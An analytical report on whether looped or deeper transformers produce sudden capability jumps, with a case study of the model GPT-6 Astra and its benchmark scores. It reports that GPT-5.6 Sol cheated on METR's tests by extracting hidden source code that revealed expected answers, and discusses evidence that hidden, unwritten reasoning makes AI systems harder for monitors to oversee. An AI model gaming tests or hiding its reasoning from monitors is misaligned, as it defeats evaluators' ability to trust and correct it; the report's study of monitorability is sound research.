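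The looped model has such a large advantage because all its tokens merge neighbouring moves at once. An inherently serial problem doesn't allow this shortcut, so the advantage is only proportional to depth. If each step takes one layer and the problem has 10,000 steps, a 64-layer model needs at least 157 forward passes and a 128-layer model needs at least 79.

### What a written step costs

At 100 tokens a second, a model takes 100 seconds to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Doubling the layers makes each token take about twice as long, so the deeper model finishes sooner only if it needs fewer than half as many tokens.

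Extra depth might use less computation than written reasoning if a model could fit several steps into one pass. Suppose a reasoning step takes four layers. A 64-layer model that writes a token after every step runs all 64 layers for each step, although one pass has room for 16. Adding 64 layers would make room for 16 more steps and use about as much computation as one extra pass through the original model, while writing those steps out would take 16 passes. LOTUS, the looped method that works on blank tokens, gained its speed by keeping its steps hidden. But large ordinary models show little sign of using later layers for later steps, so they may waste most of the extra room.

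A written token also carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits. The model still keeps some of the other information after it picks a token, because later tokens can attend to the keys and values stored for earlier ones.

In a standard transformer, later tokens have little chance to build on a result computed in a late layer. Layer 60 of a new token reads what layer 60 stored for earlier tokens, so if the model works something out at layer 60 of 64, later tokens can use it only in their last few layers. To use the result in earlier layers, the model has to write it as a token, unless its design feeds hidden states back as input, as Coconut's does.

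How much this matters depends on the size of the state the model has to carry forward. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so one token can record any of them. A chess position might take 50 tokens, so a model that rewrote the board after every move could track only 200 moves in 10,000 tokens. It could write just the moves, but then it would have to reconstruct the position inside a forward pass, where extra layers might help.

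### Reasoning models as a precedent

Serial computation has already broken a compute trend once. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated what this was worth by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed to match it:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a benchmark score from pretraining compute, using OpenAI's GPT models.
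2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score.
3. Divide that by the compute used to train GPT-4o.

The estimate was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI made similar estimates for two maths tests and for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10.

When compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase equals 1.4 years of progress, and the full range runs from zero to almost three years. But Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. A forecaster who knew only that figure would have expected less than two months of progress.

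These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had to guess which model each reasoning model was built on, had few data points, and left out other improvements in algorithms, which may have made the gain look too small. The result also depends on how many tokens the model generates while reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by 10 to 20.

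The Claude figures allow a rough estimate of the value of doubling serial steps. Epoch AI found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain was tenfold, longer thinking accounted for a factor of about 3.2. The model used 10 to 20 times as many tokens to achieve this. If each doubling contributed equally, one doubling was equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 times as much compute, or two to three months of growth. Doubling depth would help about as much if a layer step were as useful as a written one, but nobody has established that it is. Doubling depth would also require more compute per token.

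The gain was uneven across tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed almost no improvement, and reasoning did little for creative fiction or for guessing where a photo was taken. OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains in personal writing and editing. Maths improved much more, possibly because developers can check answers automatically, which gives them a clear signal to train on. A change in depth could have equally uneven effects, and the average across benchmarks would then be a poor guide to them.

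The precedent also suggests that outsiders would get little warning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company saw its first convincing results from reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before o1 came out. Outsiders could not have learned of those results from public records of training compute.

But reasoning models are an imperfect precedent for deeper models. Reasoning increased the amount a model writes by 20 to 60 times in the Claude example, while looping a model twice only doubles its depth. Reasoning also captured the easiest gain, so a deeper model now competes with models that already write thousands of tokens, rather than with the models of 2022, which answered almost at once.

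### How much can models do without writing?

Several groups have measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning, the ability that extra depth should affect most directly. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) made models answer maths problems immediately and applied METR's time-horizon method to the results. Claude Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, for a median participant in AIME, a US maths contest, though Greenblatt thought the estimates looked roughly reasonable.

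With written reasoning and tools, the same model had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's software tasks. That is some 80 times longer, but the tasks are too different for the ratio to be very informative. For a fairer comparison on a single set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

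Greenblatt also tested whether models could use filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, placed in the prompt before the answer. This raised Opus 4.5's score on the same problems from 45% to 51%. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers, and so did repeating the question several times. Telling the model that the extra tokens were there to distract it made no difference, which suggests that the gain came from the tokens themselves rather than from how the model read the instructions.

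Filler adds computation but no depth. The whole filler text is fixed in advance, so all of its tokens can go through each layer together, and the longest chain from question to answer is still one forward pass. The six-point gain therefore came from more parallel work, even though maths seems especially serial. The gain was modest, equivalent to making the time horizon about 1.3 times as long, and very long fillers often lowered the score. Greenblatt couldn't rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic.

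So a model that solves harder problems without written reasoning may be doing more in parallel or taking better individual steps, rather than using a longer chain of steps.

Better pretraining is a likely source of such gains. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models' ability without written reasoning improved as the perplexity of the base model fell. Perplexity rises with loss, and the base model is the model after pretraining. Some architectural changes also improved the ability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that the ability correlates strongly with lower perplexity, and argued that architectural improvements such as looping can improve the ability further.

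If this ability mostly follows loss, a forecast based on loss already includes most of it. Depth would add to that forecast only if a model could solve harder problems without written reasoning than its loss predicts. Saunshi's group found the same kind of surplus in small looped models.

The ability has recently grown very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks it because developers often have one AI system monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, as AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

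凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures for maths. Without writing out its work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, and they refer to a stronger student than Greenblatt's, so the two studies don't form a single trend. Still, this more than sixfold increase is far larger than the gain Opus 4.5 got from filler tokens. Lower loss and a change of architecture could each have contributed, but the maths scores alone can't separate their effects.

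### Which tasks should still gain from depth?

Extra depth should add little to long calculations with a compact state, such as multiplying large numbers or tracing a short program. A model can write each intermediate result in a few tokens, and write more tokens if it needs more steps. A deeper model might finish such a task faster, but a shallower model with enough tokens could usually solve it too.

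The case for depth is stronger when answers have to come quickly. A robot can't spend 100 seconds writing 10,000 tokens before each movement, and a voice assistant can't do so before each reply. Long documents are another promising case, because extra layers can track changes across every part of a text at once, while a written chain has to go through them in order. Theory strongly supports this, but trained models still fall well short of what it allows.

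Depth might also help with long written reasoning by making each step more reliable. Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps and a single wrong one ruins it. If the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the solution 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%. The real difference would be smaller, because models can find and fix some of their own mistakes. Depth is most likely to help with steps that a model can't easily break down further, such as choosing which approach to try. The synthetic maths problems from Ye's group are a small example, since the models had to plan before they wrote the first line.

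So far, evidence from trained models points more towards written reasoning substituting for depth. Ouro 2.6B lost its lead over Qwen3 8B on competition maths once both had learned to write long solutions. Differences in training may explain part of that reversal, but if deeper passes made each written step much more reliable, Ouro should have kept some of its lead.

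## When would extra depth appear as a sudden jump?

Extra depth is most likely to cause a sudden jump on a narrow test whose problems all need about the same number of serial steps. An index that averages many tests should move less, unless one large increase in depth gives a model enough serial steps for many of them at once. A jump on a chart is weak evidence that depth has made new problems solvable, because all-or-nothing scoring or the abrupt adoption of a new architecture can also make steady progress look sudden.

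### A threshold in what the model can compute

If a model follows pointers by doubling the length of its jumps in every layer, 5 layers cover 32 steps and 10 layers cover 1,024, ignoring a couple of layers of overhead. Doubling the depth therefore squares the model's reach. The table assumes that the model solves every problem within its reach and none beyond it.

| Test | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
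| All problems need 20 steps | 100% | 100% |
| All problems need 500 steps | 0% | 100% |
| All problems need 5,000 steps | 0% | 0% |
| Lengths spread evenly over 20 doublings, from 1 step to about a million | 25% | 50% |

If a developer added one layer at a time, the score on the spread-out test would rise by five points per layer. The score on the 500-step test would stay at zero through the eighth layer and jump to 100% with the ninth. A small change in depth can cause a jump on a test like this.

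Trained models gain less from doubling their depth. Merrill and Sabharwal fitted a line to results on their task of tracking rearranged objects. It gives a reach of about 55 moves for 12 layers and 310 for 24, a 5.7-fold increase, whereas squaring 55 would give about 3,000. The score on the spread-out test would rise from 29% to 41%, but the score on a test with only 200-move problems would still go from zero to 100%.

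The longest chain a model could follow grew even more slowly with added passes when Kohli and colleagues trained looped models on chains of memorized facts. A model trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 facts, and models trained with seven and eight passes both stopped at 16. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, 2026) ran one of these models with different numbers of passes. The model first reached 80% accuracy on 6-fact chains at the second pass and on 12-fact chains at the fifth. Each length has its own threshold, so a test that mixed many lengths would show a gradual rise in accuracy.

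Some of the most striking jumps with depth come from outside language models. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots to reach a goal. Their networks had 4 to 1,024 layers and were not transformers. Performance often jumped at a certain depth, such as 8 layers for an ant-like robot in one maze and 64 for a humanoid in another. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself toward the goal, while one with 16 layers walked upright. The score counted only time spent near the goal, so a robot that covered half the distance got no credit. This may have made the jumps sharper, but walking is clearly a new ability compared with falling.

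### A scoring rule that turns steady gains into a step

Suppose extra depth raises a model's accuracy on each step of a solution from 0.90 to 0.95. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, its chance of completing a 20-step problem rises from 0.90²⁰, or 12%, to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The score roughly triples if the grader checks only the final answer, but rises only from an average of 18 to 19 out of 20 if the grader counts correct steps.

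Each row of the table halves the error rate of the row above.

| Accuracy per step | Average correct steps out of 20 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.975 | 19.5 | 60% |

A small test can make the change look even more sudden, although no threshold is involved. The model in the first row has a 56% chance of solving none of 50 problems, so it would often seem unable to do the task.

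### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many apparent jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In one of the paper's examples, simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion.

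Wei's group suggested that depth might explain some sudden jumps, since a task with more serial steps might need proportionally more layers. They also warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. They thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

One of their examples is a reason for caution about blaming a model's failures on its architecture. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

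Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules create most apparent jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, they also found that even the small models scored above chance.

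Other researchers replied that a smooth score can measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities* had already noted that loss on the correct answers improves while accuracy is still near chance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a model can give the correct option a higher probability without getting better at distinguishing it from the wrong ones. The paper found that some abilities appeared suddenly even when measured with continuous scores, once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. If depth-dependent skills behave this way, a forecaster can use loss to predict them only after learning where that threshold is.

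Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after seeing the jump. A model that completes 36% of its tasks instead of 12% is three times as useful to someone who needs finished work, even if its accuracy per step improved only slightly.

### The same model, with and without the skill

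Later work found that luck also matters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained each model size from 200 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The split remained under a continuous score, so the scoring rule didn't create it.

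Successful runs first appeared in three-layer models and became gradually more common with depth. The most common result jumped only later, once successful runs outnumbered failures. There was therefore a real depth threshold, but a researcher who trained only one model at each depth could easily have misplaced it. Scores on a grammar task split in a similar way. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored zero.

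Suppose 20% of 40-layer training runs learn a skill and 60% of 80-layer runs do. A developer who trains one model of each depth has a 48% chance of seeing a jump from failure to success. The chance is 32% that both models fail, 12% that both succeed and 8% that only the shallower one succeeds.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when a skill appears. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On a test of repeating an earlier sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. The skill appeared when several attention heads learned to attend to the right tokens, which happened at different times in different runs. Copying those attention patterns into a checkpoint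 from just before the jump gave it most of the skill. That checkpoint already had enough layers and was missing only the attention patterns.

Further training can also produce a jump at a fixed depth. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes adding a small set of trainable parameters to one layer of Qwen3-8B. Training these parameters on questions that combined two to five fictional facts raised the model's accuracy on six-fact questions from 23% to 88%. Kohli's group saw a sudden change during training. Their model with a varying number of passes needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of four facts, but only about 8,000 more steps for each additional fact.

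### A sudden change in the input

A score can jump over time even without a threshold or a harsh scoring rule. Suppose a score rises by 10 points whenever effective depth doubles. If depth doubles every 3.4 years, as projected from past patterns, the score rises by about 3 points a year. A developer who doubles effective depth by running the whole model twice would gain all 10 points in a single release. The score would jump over time even though its relationship to effective depth remained smooth.

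If depth alone improved the score and the looped model came out six months after its predecessor, the gain would be a jump of 2.9 years. If all causes together normally added 20 points a year, the same doubling of depth would put the model only about five months ahead of trend.

Several developers may be pursuing extra depth. According to Yicai's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026), a Chinese news report on a research note by the brokerage Huatai Securities, the AI company Zhipu has made effective depth a priority for scaling and finished preliminary experiments. But developers release models at different times and may choose different numbers of passes. If their gains were similar, the average score across companies would rise over a year or two, while the best available score could jump with the first successful release.

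### From narrow tests to broad indices

Suppose an index averages 40 tests. If extra depth raises two of them from zero to 100% and leaves the rest unchanged, the index rises by five points. Someone who follows only those two tests sees a sudden jump, while someone who follows the index might mistake it for ordinary progress. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes the same contrast between gradual improvement on average and abrupt changes on individual tasks.

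Averaging also reduces the effects of scoring and luck, because short problems improve earlier than long ones and a training run that misses one skill may gain another. It does less to reduce the effect of a sudden change of architecture, which can raise many scores in the same release.

Averaging hides thresholds only when models cross them at different times. Doubling the depth in one release would take a model past every threshold between the old depth and the new one. If half of the 40 tests had such thresholds, the index could jump by 50 points. The evidence so far makes such a jump unlikely. At equal compute, small looped models improved reliably only on very simple reasoning exercises, and models that write out their reasoning can already get around many depth limits.

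### Data that would separate the explanations

One overall score isn't enough to identify the cause of a jump. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Any of these explanations could explain that difference.

Scores broken down by problem length would be more useful. The table compares the two worked examples, assuming a model can't guess the answers.

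| Steps in the problem | Reach rises from 32 to 1,024 steps | Accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% → 100% | 59% → 77% |
| 20 | 100% → 100% | 12% → 36% |
| 50 | 0% → 100% | 0.5% → 8% |
| 500 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| 2,000 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

A higher threshold helps only with problems whose length falls between the old threshold and the new one. Better accuracy per step also helps with short problems, but does almost nothing for very long ones.

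*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines emergence in terms of a sequence of models and a specific measurement. To study depth, researchers would need a sequence of models that differ in little else. A looped model makes this fairly easy because they can run the same parameters with different numbers of passes. They would have to stay within the range used in training, because models such as Huginn do badly with fewer passes.

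Researchers could also look for progress before the final answer is right. Massoli and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's hidden states to read the intermediate facts in a chain, and these facts became readable in order over successive passes. Changing one of them inside the model changed the later facts and the answer, so the model was using them. A measure like this could show that a model was halfway through a chain while its accuracy was still zero.

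Ruling out luck would require several training runs at each depth, which is too expensive for the largest models. Zhao's group tried a cheaper method on two small Qwen models, resetting the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times and continuing training from each reset. On a multiple-choice test, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter versions fell into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter versions all scored around or above chance. This method captures only some of the luck in a full training run, because most of the model isn't reset.

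Researchers could also give the shallower model extra training on the task. If it catches up, as Qwen3-8B largely did on six-fact questions, it already had enough layers. To find out whether a jump came from a sudden increase in depth, researchers would need to plot scores against effective depth as well as release date. For closed models, they can do this only if developers disclose the number of layers and passes.

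## Did GPT-6 Astra depart from the trend?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was at most about a month ahead of the trend on a broad index of AI ability. It made a much larger leap on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and it may be three years ahead on problems it must answer without written reasoning. OpenAI probably built Astra with loops, but the public evidence can't show how much of these gains came from extra depth.

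### What is known about the architecture

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) adds in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that only part of the model uses it, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. Kahn also describes looping as a way to use less compute on each prompt. In published experiments, looping saved parameter memory but not compute per layer, so any reduction in compute per prompt would have to come from using a smaller model or generating fewer tokens.

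Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that this doesn't confirm a looped design, because a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that description. He still thinks Astra very likely uses loops, given the report and the technique's results in earlier research.

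The statement doesn't give the ratio of Astra's depth to that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which matters most here. If Sol is one of the "present frontier models", both models could have from half to twice GPT-4's depth. Astra could then be up to four times as deep as Sol, or shallower. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best earlier models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, which would make a two- or threefold increase possible.

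If Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, it would be close to the projected trend, since three and a half years passed between the two. But if OpenAI's models had stayed at about the same depth since GPT-4, as open models largely have, the whole doubling would have happened in one release.

Outside guesses put Astra at three or four passes, but they depend on how much of the model repeats. Suppose GPT-4 has 100 layers, which would limit Astra to an effective depth of 200. A 60-layer model could run its whole stack three times, for a depth of 180. If only 20 of its layers repeated, it could run them eight times and reach exactly 200. Pachocki's statement also leaves open whether OpenAI could run Astra with more passes than it uses now.

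### Broad indices

Astra scored 166 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the four-point gain over Sol equals about 15 weeks of progress. Astra came out about ten weeks after Sol, so it was roughly five weeks ahead of the trend. Its two-point lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress.

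Even that small jump may appear only because the baseline is outdated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes METR's finding that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as in the year and a half before. If the whole frontier now gains 28 points a year, we would expect a gain of about five points in ten weeks, and Astra gained four.

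Astra's results were uneven across subjects. It set a record of 170 on the index's maths version but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports equally uneven results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-level maths (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4 | 52.6 | 64.6 |
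| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 72.7 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| General index (Artificial Analysis) | 60.9 | 65.7 | 61.2 |

On the general index, Astra barely improved on Sol and was well behind Fable 5.1. Neither this index nor Epoch AI's shows a large jump, but the two combine different tests, so a forecaster's view of which model leads could depend on which index they use.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to improve exponentially, and the original plot had a doubling time of four months. At that pace, the time horizon grows by about half in ten weeks, so Astra would have to improve on Sol by clearly more than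 that to count as a jump.

Sol is a poor baseline for this comparison, though, because its result when METR (2026) tested it in June depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

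Progress was also weaker on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### ARC-AGI-3 in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a small turn-based game without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. OpenAI's announcement lists scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. According to a footnote that applies only to Astra's score, OpenAI ran Astra with different software settings.

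ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

Sol's 7.8% appears to come from the standard setup. A commenter in kibae's thread *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an estimate from the benchmark's scorecard that Sol would score about 30% in the setup OpenAI used for Astra.

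| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 |
| Provider adapter | About 30% (estimate) | 99.9% | About 70 |

The published 92-point gain therefore reflects both a better model and a more favourable setup. Switching Sol to the adapter would add about 22 points, and switching Astra to it adds 37, so the setup accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the gain. The rest is still a very large gain for ten weeks. The strongest earlier model on this test was Claude Opus 5, not Sol. OpenAI lists it at 30.2%, so the best score with the standard setup roughly doubled.

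This gain can't be converted into months of progress, because the benchmark was too new to have a reliable earlier rate of improvement. ARC Prize calls the gain a step change in frontier capabilities, and the scores support that description for this kind of game. With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels.

The results don't point clearly to hidden depth. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% with the adapter. If that setting leaves almost no reasoning to preserve, most of the 61.5-point difference must come from keeping earlier moves and results available. A game also lasts many turns, so a model can build up a long serial computation even if it writes little before each move.

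Better notes may explain some of the gain. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording object positions, rules and planned moves in a few symbols. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Such notes let a model do more with each token it writes, without needing extra layers.

### Problems answered without writing

Astra departed most from an earlier forecast on problems that it had to answer immediately. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 tests with written reasoning switched off, and estimates that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes. Before Astra, the same researchers had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

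If Astra's true figure is 30 minutes, it reached that level more than three years ahead of the trend. But the estimate depends on assuming that Astra would fail ten hypothetical tests. The researchers normally fit a curve of success rate against human completion time and find where it crosses 50%. Astra scored at least 98% on ten tests, so the curve was almost flat and gave an implausible 2.5 hours. Adding the hypothetical failures, on problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

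Without the tests that Astra had nearly mastered, the estimate was 9 minutes instead, which would put Astra only about a year ahead of the forecast. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from under a minute to about an hour. Unlike the older models, Astra had a new prompt that helped it answer without reasoning.

The raw scores are more reliable than the time estimate. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. The selected results below show where it improved most.

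| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of up to 10 lookups | 63% | 100% |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| School exam questions with written answers | 69% | 78% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The researchers see much better performance on tasks that require serial reasoning and a smaller gain on exam questions, which rely more on knowledge. Both results fit a deeper model. The small gains on Sudoku and KenKen fit less well, since those puzzles also take many dependent steps. The lookup result doesn't require a deeper model, because in theory five layers are enough to follow ten pointers. GPT-5.5 therefore almost certainly had enough layers but lacked a reliable method for using them.

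Astra also gained from filler tokens, which add parallel computation but no depth. Putting the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt raised its score on competition maths from 77% to 89%, about twice Claude Opus 4.5's gain on a similar set of problems.

### Which explanation fits best?

The best numerical case for depth comes from earlier results on the same tests. Among open models, the time horizon without written reasoning doubled for each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would take 1.8 to 2.7 times as many layers, close to the increase that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible. But the researchers warned that several other factors could have distorted the open-model result. Deeper open models also tend to have more parameters, so some of the effect attributed to depth is probably due to size.

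Better pretraining could produce the same improvement, since OpenAI's models have recently reached lower loss, and lower loss is linked to greater ability without written reasoning. Loops may have contributed to the lower loss, so both explanations could be partly right.

Published results at equal compute suggest that looping plays a modest role in scores on the broad index. In those results, looping saved at best about six weeks of compute growth. Even if compute were the only source of progress on the index, that would add fewer than two points, less than half of Astra's gain over Sol. Looping could have a larger effect on reasoning, but the surplus in small looped models was reliable only on very simple exercises.

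Raschka thinks that improved training methods and data account for most of Astra's success, and that The Information overestimated the contribution of looping. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research. Reinforcement learning is an especially plausible cause of the improvement in computer use, because OpenAI reportedly bought tens of thousands of Macs for models to practise on. On a test of finding items on a screen, Astra scored 92.7%, compared with Sol's 76.9%.

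Reinforcement learning has also sped up progress in particular subjects before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration concentrated in maths and programming, where software can check the answers. Astra fits this pattern in maths but less well in software engineering, where its gains over Sol were mostly smaller. Scale may have mattered too. Nvidia's chief executive said Astra was training on about 100,000 of the company's Grace Blackwell chips, but the training compute can't be calculated without knowing how long the run lasted.

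Some people treat Astra's shorter written reasoning as a sign that it now does more of its reasoning in hidden passes, but Raschka argues that stronger models need fewer written steps whatever their architecture, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Astra writes fewer tokens than Sol at the same accuracy, but GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, also uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance.

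Sheffield and colleagues are more open to a role for depth, though their claim is about monitoring rather than benchmark scores. They argue that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant reason why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Pachocki says that monitoring is becoming more fragile for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

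Raschka's comparison shows that a model can reason more briefly without loops, but it doesn't rule out loops in Astra. A deeper model could also make fewer mistakes and fit more steps into each forward pass, and either would shorten its written reasoning. Training is the simpler explanation for most of Astra's gains, but depth may plausibly have contributed to the results it gets without written reasoning.

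### What OpenAI could disclose

Astra can't settle the question because OpenAI changed the training, and probably the architecture, in the same release, and has published no version of Astra that differs only in depth. According to Kahn, Pachocki has said that OpenAI will share more about the architecture.

The first is Sol's depth, which would show whether Astra is deeper. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same counting method for both. OpenAI could do this without revealing the design. To distinguish loops from ordinary layers, it would also need to say which layers repeat and how many passes it used in training and in the released model.

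Even a full description of the architecture would not show what depth contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train smaller models with and without loops on the same data and compute, give both the same reinforcement learning, and publish their scores with and without written reasoning. If it trained Astra with a variable number of passes, it could also test it with different numbers of passes within that range. Running Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter would be much cheaper and would replace the 30% estimate with a measured score.

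## How should a forecast include a change of architecture?

Forecasters usually count architecture changes as part of algorithmic progress, which they model as a multiplier on compute that grows smoothly from year to year. This works well enough for a change worth a few weeks of progress. But it misdates a change whose value grows with scale, and it doesn't capture a change that makes certain problems solvable only above a certain depth. A forecaster who expects a large change in depth should model it separately and state which of these effects it would have.

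### Architecture inside the yearly multiplier

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If developers need a sixth as much compute each year as they did the year before, a forecaster can multiply the annual growth factor for compute by six to get the growth factor for effective compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used the same definition. Early estimates faced two difficulties. Most benchmarks lasted only a year or two before models reached the top, and compute and algorithms improved together, so it was hard to tell which had caused a gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces both difficulties in three steps:

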